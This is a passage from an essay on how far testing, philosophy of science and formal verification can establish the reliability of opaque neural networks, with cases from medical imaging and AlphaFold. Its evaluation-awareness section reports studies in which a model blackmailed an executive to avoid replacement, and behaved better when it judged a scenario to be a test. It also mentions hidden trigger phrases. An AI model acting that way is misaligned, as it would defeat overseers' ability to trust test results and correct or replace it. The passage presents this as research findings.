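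Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

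### How researchers confirmed the cues

During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and examined what they relied on. In the usual training data, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. On data from other hospitals, the networks lost about half their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues then used positive and negative images from a single region of Spain, and still found a large drop in performance.

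The search for the cues had three steps.

1. Saliency maps, a type of heatmap, showed which points in an image affected the output most. They often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.
2. A separate pair of networks learned to change negative images so that they looked like positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers.
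3. DeGrave and colleagues altered suspected cues by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85. That is enough to take an output from 0.1% to 99.9%. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

The third step gives the strongest evidence because it changes the cue but not the lungs. It doesn't require access to the weights, so a hospital could do it with a rented network. But someone must first suspect the marker, and here the suspicion came partly from the saliency maps, which do require that access.

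DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether simpler models are safer. They tried a simpler network and a logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features. The gap between internal and external performance did not shrink, because the markers were a simple way to fit the data.

Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on a misleading cue if the cue is present at both hospitals. For example, if men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray can use it to predict COVID-19 without detecting any sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that networks trained to recognise sex could also do so at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could score well at many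 hospitals and still miss newly arrived patients, who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

Some cues affect the whole image, so they are hard to remove, and cropping out the corners would not help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can act as cues in COVID-19 data.

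*RoentMod* (2026) makes such checks systematic. It uses an image generator to add signs of one disease to real X-rays of healthy chests, and radiologists reject the unrealistic results. Researchers then run existing diagnostic networks on the original and altered X-rays. If a network's output for a second disease rises although the radiologists see no sign of it, the network is using the first disease as a cue for the second. Accuracy on ordinary test data would not show this fault, because the two diseases often occur together there.

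### Does a test of one network apply to the next?

Suppose the makers retrain the hospital's network next year on new scans. The old test gave an error rate of 5%, and the hospital wants to know whether it can still rely on that figure.

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how well a particular trained network performs, which is easy to answer with a few thousand held-out cases. The second, which matters to anyone who plans to retrain, is how well the training procedure performs, meaning the average error rate of the networks it would produce across possible training sets of size n.

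Here the black box is the training procedure. A tester can run it any finite number of times, on real or invented data, and can examine the resulting networks as closely as they like, but can't read the procedure's code. Suppose the tester wants to certify that the procedure's average error rate is below some limit τ, and accepts a risk of at most α of certifying a procedure that doesn't meet the limit. With N labelled examples in total, and leaving out a small correction that vanishes for large N, the theorem states that

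chance of certifying a good procedure ≤ α × [(M − R)/(M − τ)]^(N/n),

where R is the procedure's true average error rate and M is the highest error rate that any function could have.

For the hospital's network, let the training set have n = 100,000 scans, with 2,000 more for testing, so N = 102,000. The true average error rate is 5%, the limit is 10%, the accepted risk is 5% and M is 100%. The chance of certifying this perfectly good procedure is then at most

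5% × (0.95/0.90)^1.02 ≈ 5.3%.

A tester who ignored the data and issued certificates at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. An 80% chance of issuing a certificate would take at least 51 times as many scans as the training set contains, or more than five million.

An imaginary bad procedure shows why. It is identical to the good one, except that it produces a network that is wrong about every scan if the training data include a scan of one rare kind. If a random training set has a 5.3% chance of including one, the bad procedure's average error rate is 0.947 × 5% + 0.053 × 100%, or about 10%, so the tester may certify it no more than 5% of the time. But the tester's own 102,000 scans have an almost 95% chance of including none of the rare kind, and the tester can't find it by guessing because there are infinitely many possible scans. When the tester has no scans of the rare kind,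 every training run has the same result as with the good procedure. A tester who certified the good procedure much more than 5% of the time would therefore certify the bad one more than the allowed 5% of the time.

A training procedure is stable if leaving out one training example barely changes the results. Luo and Barber prove that assuming stability doesn't help the tester unless the procedure is so stable that practically every training set leads to the same error rate. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that black-box tests can't readily establish stability either. Suppose a procedure counts as stable if one extra training example noticeably changes no more than 5% of predictions. Even if such changes never happen, a tester who is limited to ten full training runs and accepts a 5% risk of error has at most an 8.4% chance of certifying the procedure as stable.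 An 80% chance requires at least 54 runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

These theorems cover the worst case, including procedures that fail in ways no sensible engineer would expect. In practice, people know something about their procedures. After 50 image classifiers have scored within a few tenths of a point of 75.9%, it is reasonable to expect about the same from the fifty-first, assuming the procedure has no rare failures. The 50 runs can't confirm that assumption. The expectation also covers only ordinary photographs, since the same 50 networks differed widely on pixelated ones.

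The hospital should therefore test the retrained network as a new product. A fresh sample of 2,000 scans is enough to estimate its average error rate. The hospital should also repeat the checks on particular scanners, cues and stress conditions, since a new random seed alone can change their results. A chatbot whose developer updates it every few weeks needs the same retesting after each update.

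### When the test itself is a cue

In the cases above, the inputs changed between the test and later use. A language model can also respond differently to the same request when something about it suggests a test. A model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. An artificial-looking scenario can reveal where the input came from, as the metal token did on the X-ray.

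*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of a model carrying out a task with tools than on transcripts of conversations.

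Developers also count how often a model's output mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report released with the model, this happened in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model could be recognizing tests more often than that, because it may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models a fictional office job in which they could avoid replacement by blackmailing a company executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to one conclusion may also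 have affected its behaviour. But in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence from OpenAI models that awareness of a test reduces covert rule-breaking.

A calculation shows what this could do to a test result. Take the two blackmail rates as fixed, and suppose that the model concludes it is in a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real cases. Then

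rate in the test = 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11%,

rate in use = 0.1 × 6.5% + 0.9 × 55.1% ≈ 50%.

More test runs would only narrow the interval around 11%. Drawing the requests at random from real ones would not solve the problem if the network could still distinguish the test setting from real use. The statistical methods in the earlier sections assume that test cases resemble cases in use, but here the two differ in the one respect that changes the network's behaviour.

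A model may behave differently in a test without any intention to deceive. It may be more careful when a question looks like an exam, and so behave better than it would in use. It may also treat an implausible story as fiction and play along, and so behave worse. Both effects make the result hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests but saw so much evaluation awareness that it considered the tests weak evidence about the model either way.

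Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. They can then ask the model, or another one, to distinguish the tests from real use, and revise any that it recognises as tests. Realistic tests offer less protection against deliberate concealment by a network's makers, because cryptographic work shows that a network can contain behaviour that no practical black-box test will reveal.

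## Is a good record enough to call an opaque network reliable?

Tests can miss some of a network's behaviour, but that doesn't settle whether people may rely on a well-tested one, since they rely on many things that could contain a hidden fault. Some philosophers of science hold that a good record, together with sound testing practice, can justify belief in a network's outputs. Others hold that these can't justify belief as long as nobody understands what the outputs depend on. Few on either side think a test score is enough by itself.

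### Scorzato's argument

Scorzato argues that statistics alone can't establish how reliable a network is. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Every estimate of error rests on assumptions.
2. Data alone can't justify those assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case.
3. People therefore need other grounds for accepting a model's assumptions, and to weigh those grounds they must know what the assumptions are.
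4. A model's assumptions include everything needed to reproduce its outputs. Nobody knows which details of a network's training matter, so the list may have to include the training data and every starting weight.
5. Nobody can review a list with billions of entries, so nobody can properly assess how reliable the network is.

The second step raises the problem of underdetermination again, because for every possible answer about a new scan, some network with a perfect record gives that answer. Long testing doesn't remove the problem. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before finding conditions in which the laws fail.

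Scorzato accepts that all of this applies to physics too. He thinks physics is better off because its models make few assumptions and use the same ones for a huge range of phenomena. The strength of gravity in a formula for pendulums, for example, has to match the strength measured with falling stones. A network's weights aren't checked this way, since developers usually retrain them for each new task and don't require them to stay close to their old values.

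He doesn't ask anyone to follow a calculation step by step. Nobody can do that for a large physics simulation, but a few equations determine all its operations, and people can examine those equations.

The length of the list also affects error bars. To put an error bar on a prediction, researchers choose a set of alternative models and calculate how much their predictions differ. Physicists largely agree on which alternatives to include. The choice is much more arbitrary for a network, because it has countless slightly different alternatives that are no more complicated than it is. In the toy network with two equal features, for example, the choice of prior determined the error bar.

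### When to withhold a prediction

A scientific model normally comes with a statement of where it applies, in terms of things people can measure. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g the strength of gravity. For a length of one metre, T is about 2.0 seconds. The derivation assumes small swings. If the pendulum swings 10° to each side, the formula is wrong by about 0.2%, and at 60° it is wrong by about 7%. Anyone with a protractor can tell when to stop using it.

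According to Scorzato, developers almost never provide such a statement for a network, because they don't know which features it has learned to use. The hospital could write "adult chest scans from this scanner", but nobody would have thought to list the metal tokens and inverted colours that the X-ray networks at Mount Sinai could draw on. A scientific model can also depend on something its authors overlooked, though Scorzato thinks this is rare for the best ones.

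If the network is fixed and the sample is random, the interval of 4.0% to 6.0% around the hospital's 5% is valid whatever the network computes. Scorzato therefore seems wrong, in this case, to treat a test score as one more estimate that depends on the model's own assumptions. His argument is much stronger against claims about other hospitals.

It is also doubtful that every detail of training always counts as an assumption. Scorzato himself says that a few simple rules would be enough if there were evidence that the remaining details make no difference. The 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed provide such evidence for ordinary photographs, but not for pixelated ones. So a claim about average accuracy on familiar inputs can rest on a short list of assumptions, while a claim about unfamiliar inputs may need a very long one.

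### Reliability without looking inside

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek defend a view they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they don't know how eyes work.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable, even when it is too fast and complex for anyone to follow: verification and validation, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. People can examine all four without following the computation. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) makes the same case for medical AI.

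Durán argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that a high score is not enough to make a network reliable. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including 730 of people wanted for or convicted of crimes, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result didn't come from overfitting. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because nothing in science supports inferring a crime from the shape of a face. For him, reliability also depends on how well a system fits with established science and whether it has survived debate among researchers.

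Durán adds that looking inside the network would not have helped, because a list of the facial traits it used wouldn't show that those traits indicate crime. That is right, but looking inside can still discredit a result, as when saliency maps helped to expose the COVID-19 networks that relied on markers in the corner of an X-ray.

Reliabilism also has an old difficulty called the generality problem. A process has a success rate only for a particular class of cases. The hospital's network is right on 95% of all scans, 98.9% of sharp ones and about half of those from the old scanner. A doctor with a sharp scan from the old scanner could reasonably ask which figure applies. Expert knowledge helps to choose the class, but only when somebody suspects that a difference between cases matters. If the network depends on an unnoticed cue, nobody will have measured its success rate on scans that lack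 it.

### Is a network like an instrument or an expert?

Scientists rely on thermometers and on each other without checking everything. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that their reasons for doing so don't carry over to neural networks.

He first rejects the idea that a good record is enough. The record of deep learning in general is weak evidence, since nobody can count the failed attempts. The record of one network is stronger evidence, but networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Many real populations also have fat tails, which means that extreme cases are fairly common and very varied. A test set can include many of them and still miss most kinds of extreme case.

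Some instruments work through a physical process that people don't need to understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. They could rely on a telescope because light from a planet caused the image in the same way every time. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed from known principles. Duede thinks a network is more like a simulation than a telescope, but nobody knows which principles its procedure follows or when they apply.

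The contrast with the telescope is less sharp than he suggests, because a physical process also connects a tumour to the scan. A more important difference is how far we can generalize from each test result. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20° and 30° will almost certainly be right at 25°, because mercury expands smoothly. We can't assume the same of a network, because its output can change completely between two scans that look identical.

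Someone can examine an expert's reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them in this way. He still believes that scientists can be justified in trusting networks. He expects the justification to come from new methods that study networks by experiment, as scientists study natural objects.

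The question hardly matters for some uses. Philosophers distinguish discovery, where an idea may come from anywhere, from justification, where people need evidence for it. Suppose a network suggests 100 molecules as possible drugs, and chemists test them all and find five that work. The laboratory tests are the evidence for those five, so the network's opacity does no harm. Duede and Scorzato agree on this, but Scorzato excludes systems that act too quickly for anyone to check and uses in which it matters how many cases the system missed.

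The hospital's network belongs partly in that last group. If every patient with a positive output has a biopsy, the biopsies will reveal the false alarms. But patients with a negative output go home with only that output as evidence that they have no tumour, so nobody finds the missed tumours until they grow.

### Who answers for the outputs?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects to opaque networks for a different reason. Modern research depends on large teams in which nobody can check everyone else's work. According to a widely held view, this is acceptable only because scientists can trust one another, and trust here means more than expecting good results. A colleague who fakes data, unlike a rope that snaps, betrays that trust and can be held to account.

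Scientists who use an instrument they don't understand can trust the people who built it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that scientists can't rely on a network's builders in this way, because no person can know everything relevant to how the network reaches its outputs. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for it, including for choices that involve values, such as how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

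Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they can't explain everything the child does. Human minds are opaque too, even to the people who have them, so if trust required a full account of how someone reached a conclusion, nobody could trust any scientist. He also points out that many models used in science are simple enough to understand, and often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features.

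Koskinen answered that a scientist can at least explain, on request, the criteria behind each classification. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters compares such a scientist to a radiologist diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, who can point to the deposits in a brain scan and describe her training and past accuracy. Software can provide similar information about a network, and developers can test whether the features the software highlights affect the output, for example by covering them up. Peters denies that he considers reliability sufficient. He also wants experts to validate the network, developers to monitor it, and its explanations to be reasonably faithful to what it computes.

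*Of opaque oracles* replies more simply that scientists don't need to trust the network, as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it properly for the intended use. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends the philosopher Baron's related claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive evidence for it.

Peters's comparison with human minds shows that we shouldn't demand complete transparency. *Of opaque oracles* is also right, within limits, that someone can still answer for the results. The researchers who ran the hospital's test can vouch for the 5% figure, but not for how the network trades missed tumours against false alarms in a group of patients they never scored separately. Koskinen's worry about hidden value choices still applies there.

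### The case of AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is perhaps the best example of an opaque network with an excellent record. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, reports that by 2020 scientists had determined about 170,000 structures, mostly by slow and expensive experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, roughly 1,200 for every structure known in 2020.

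The evidence includes an unusually good kind of test. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) describes a blind trial that research groups have entered every two years since 1994. They predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so the answers can't have leaked into the training data. A standard score is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If the shares are 75%, 90%, 97% and 100%, the score is 90.5. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a campaign blog, notes that researchers regarded a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy and that AlphaFold 2 was the first system to reach it. The prediction in the example passes that mark with a quarter of its amino acids more than 1 ångström out of place.

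AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match an experiment. Users treat scores above 90 as very high confidence. The network learned to produce these scores by training on known structures, so they need checking against experiments just as the predictions do.

Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues concluded from such comparisons that the predictions are "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that experiments should confirm, according to Berkeley Lab. They note that AlphaFold leaves out some features of a protein's environment, and that one chain of amino acids can form more than one crystal structure. A single predicted shape can't match two structures, however high its confidence score. Terwilliger considers confirmation particularly necessary for the parts of a protein that carry out its function,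 which are the parts drug designers care about most.

If even 1% of the 200 million structures were badly wrong, the collection would contain two million bad ones, and only the confidence scores or new experiments could help find them. Zakharova writes that most users take the structures at face value. Structural biologists may be more cautious, since the AAUP-NC blog cites a survey in which only 6% of them usually or always trust AlphaFold's results.

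Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, suggest that the best explanation of AlphaFold's success is that it represents important aspects of proteins accurately. Philosophers have long defended scientific theories in the same way, arguing that their success would otherwise be a miracle. The inference depends on how common accurate representation is among candidate networks to begin with. Suppose that one candidate network in 100 represents its target accurately, and that all such networks pass the trial, along with 5% of the others. Then only about one in six of the networks that pass represents its target accurately.

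Researchers can learn more by altering a protein so that the physics changes and checking whether the prediction changes too. Brown and Segall (2026), who work for the drug-design software company Optibrium, discuss such tests on co-folding models, which predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. In some cases the models kept placing the molecule in almost the same position after changes to the protein that should have weakened or prevented binding. This is what we would expect from a model that recognises a familiar protein and puts the molecule where it usually goes, rather than one that has learned which forces hold the molecule in place.

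Ordinary benchmarks would not easily reveal this. Brown and Segall point out that the public collection of structures reflects what scientists could solve and chose to publish. A molecule that doesn't bind to a protein produces no joint structure, so the collection contains few examples of failed binding for training or testing a network.

Reliabilists can argue from the blind trials that AlphaFold's predictions are usually close for proteins like those in the trials, and that researchers are justified in using them as a starting point. They can add that researchers found the weakness by testing altered proteins, without having to look inside a model. Song (2026) traces AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with other scientific results and communities, which is close to Durán's view. Scorzato's side can argue that success on published structures didn't show which features the co-folding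 models use, or where their predictions stop being valid. But the tests on altered proteins were about how molecules bind, so they don't show that AlphaFold is unreliable at predicting the shapes of ordinary proteins.

Zakharova asks whether an untested prediction can count as scientific knowledge. She finds computational reliabilism insufficient because nobody can validate a new structure against data or theory that don't exist yet. She compares AlphaFold with a guru who has a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, but whose next prediction still wouldn't count as knowledge. Yet she concludes that AlphaFold's predictions do count, because it may have found a principle of folding that science can use even if no human can ever read it. The altered proteins are a reason for caution, since they show that a related model can do well without learning the principle that matters.

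### Drugs and doctors

Defenders of opaque networks often point out that people take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Zakharova, whose example is paracetamol, accepts as scientific knowledge that it reduces fever, but not that it will do so for a particular patient. Defenders also commonly compare trusting a network to trusting a doctor, whose mind is opaque too. People have several grounds for relying on either drugs or doctors.

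| Support | Drug | Radiologist | Scan-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a sample | Clinical trials | Exams and past cases | Test set |
| Little change between test and use | Same molecule in every pill | Habits change slowly | Same weights until the next update |
| Knowledge of where failures are likely | Chemistry and physiology | Anatomy and long experience of human error | Very limited |
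| Reasons that others can check | None | Can point to the shadow on the scan | Partial, from heatmaps |

The drug column shows that we can sometimes rely on something without knowing why it works. A large trial with random assignment can establish that a drug works on average in patients like those who took part, and a random test set can similarly establish how well a network performs on average on cases like those tested. The rule of three limits what either can show about rare harms, so regulators continue to collect reports after a drug goes on sale. A hospital can monitor a network in the same way, though a missed tumour is harder to notice than a drug side effect such as a rash.

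When doctors give a drug to patients who differ from those in its trial, they can also draw on knowledge of how the body handles the drug. If they know that the kidneys remove it, for example, they can lower the dose for someone whose kidneys are failing. We have no comparable knowledge of a typical network. Most people would guess that using a different scanner or inverting the image makes no difference to a network's output, but for some networks it does.

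Radiologists provide a further safeguard because the reasons they give are useful even when they aren't the real cause of the diagnosis. If one points to a shadow, a colleague can judge whether it suggests a tumour. Peters is right that heatmaps can sometimes serve this purpose, but a map that highlights the lung doesn't show what the network found there. Radiologists also differ from one another, so a second reading catches some mistakes, while a second copy of the same network will repeat every mistake of the first.

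The comparison therefore supports relying on a well-tested network for patients like those in the test, as long as it is monitored, even if no one can explain how it works. It doesn't support this for very different patients, because in those cases doctors depend on knowing how a drug acts or how a colleague reasons. A hospital would need some equivalent knowledge of what its network responds to.

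## What can be established by examining the inside of a network?

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate what they imply for a whole set of inputs at once, including untested ones. The calculation amounts to a proof if it covers every input in the set. A calculation that relies on approximations gives only an estimate, but it may still be more accurate than an estimate from test runs.

### Proving a property for every input

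Take a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose someone wants to prove that y is never negative. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with the range of values it could take and carries those ranges through the network.

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
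3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This range covers every possible input, but it is too wide, because y only runs from 0 to 2. An output of −1 would require x₁ to be 0 in one half of the formula and 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if they could reach their worst values independently. It therefore fails to prove that y is never negative, even though this is true, so a failed proof of this kind is not evidence of a fault.

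Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then y = 2x₂. Otherwise the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, which completes the proof. But each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Verification programs therefore use range calculations to settle most cases and split only the rest.

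Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the next round, which again compared the programs by their speed and the size of the problems they can handle.

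Most such work proves local robustness, which means that small changes to one input don't change the answer. For the hospital, a program might prove that changing every point of a scan by up to a thousandth of the full brightness range can't alter the diagnosis. That would rule out the adversarial change described earlier. But the diagnosis could still be wrong, and the proof doesn't apply to the next patient's scan or to the same scan turned by two degrees. If the hospital attempts the proof for all 2,000 test scans and succeeds for 1,700, the program can probably certify 85% of similar scans, give or take 1.6 points, but that is a statistical estimate and not a proof.

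The hospital would rather prove that the network never labels a scan with a large, obvious tumour as clear. That would require a formula that defines an obvious tumour in terms of the scan's 262,144 brightness values, and nobody knows one.

Language models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that in the worst case, a black-box verifier would have to try them all, because any untested prompt might be the exception. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs that a program can analyse as a whole, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. Developers could instead build models whose outputs can't change much when their inputs change slightly. The same paper objects that this would limit how sharply a model can switch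 its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use, and that a model needs sharp switches to carry out an algorithm.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Someone who knows how a network works may not need to check its inputs one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could try them all and find the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks.

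Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. Here the algorithm was simple. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller. If the inputs are 12, 11, 9 and 5, the 12 gets about 76% of the attention, the 11 about 22% and the 9 about 2%. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, so its answer is 12. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of cases.

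Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can cause an error only if one of those numbers could do so alone. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Any other input counts as correct if the network answers correctly on all the simpler sequences made from that input's numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and allow for the largest error the approximations could introduce.

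| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows addresses the weakness that made the interval for y too wide. Suppose one part of a network adds 10v to a score and another subtracts 10v, give or take 1, where v is either 0 or 1. The worst cases for the two parts, taken separately, are 0 and −11, which add up to −11. But if the predictable −10v is first moved into the other part, it cancels the 10v there, and the worst case is only −1. This requires knowing which part of the calculation is predictable.

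Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to judge both how accurate and how simple an explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn algebraic operations. Its own explanation led to shorter proofs and higher guaranteed accuracy than the earlier ones, which it argues did not fully explain the networks.

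The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each push a score up or down by 1. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and then multiplied them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

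People also have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores proofs based on a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the original network's activations into simpler features. So far, useful guarantees exist only for small mathematical tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

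### Estimating rare outputs from activations

A worst-case guarantee can be useless even when a typical-case estimate would be quite accurate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for such estimates in transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight artificial sources, such as strings of random Spanish tokens or Python code, choosing each token independently. The rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest score as the next token.

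Wu and Hilton chose target tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true frequencies by running each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these events to occur even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which concentrates on risky inputs. Someone with the weights can use the gradient to estimate which inputs are risky, because it shows roughly how much each possible token would raise the target's score. One version adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination, such as a repeated word at the end.

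Another approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that causes the event. Its better version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the model's final step for many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, so n runs produce n² artificial cases. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is large once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each part will be large about six or seven times, probably never in the same run, but the recombined cases give an estimate of around one in 100 million. If large values of one part tend to occur with small values of the other, this estimate is too high.

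Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombination came next. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton nevertheless want better methods that don't depend on finding an input that produces the target. They give the example of a program that turns an input into a 256-bit code called a hash. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Finding a model's secret trigger phrase could be just as hard. Extrapolation may also fail in that case, because activations from ordinary prompts may contain no trace of the trigger.

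Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and added a method that divides a rare event into less rare steps. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them slightly and repeats the selection. If a tenth are kept at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

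The methods make different kinds of error. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero. Recombination's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest events. The stepwise method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. It may also explore some activations that no possible text could produce.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used is

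penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Under this rule, recombination beat the stepwise method because it tended to err on the high side. When the penalties were roughly equal, the stepwise method was better or about level. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might prefer the estimates that are too high, while someone with few people to investigate alarms might not.

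Even the "true" probabilities need error bars. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its measured frequency is about 48% of its value. Parulekar and Liu say their method is meant to aid diagnosis, not to certify safety. Both papers test only how small models choose a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually involves long answers or a series of actions.

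### Can calculation replace sampling?

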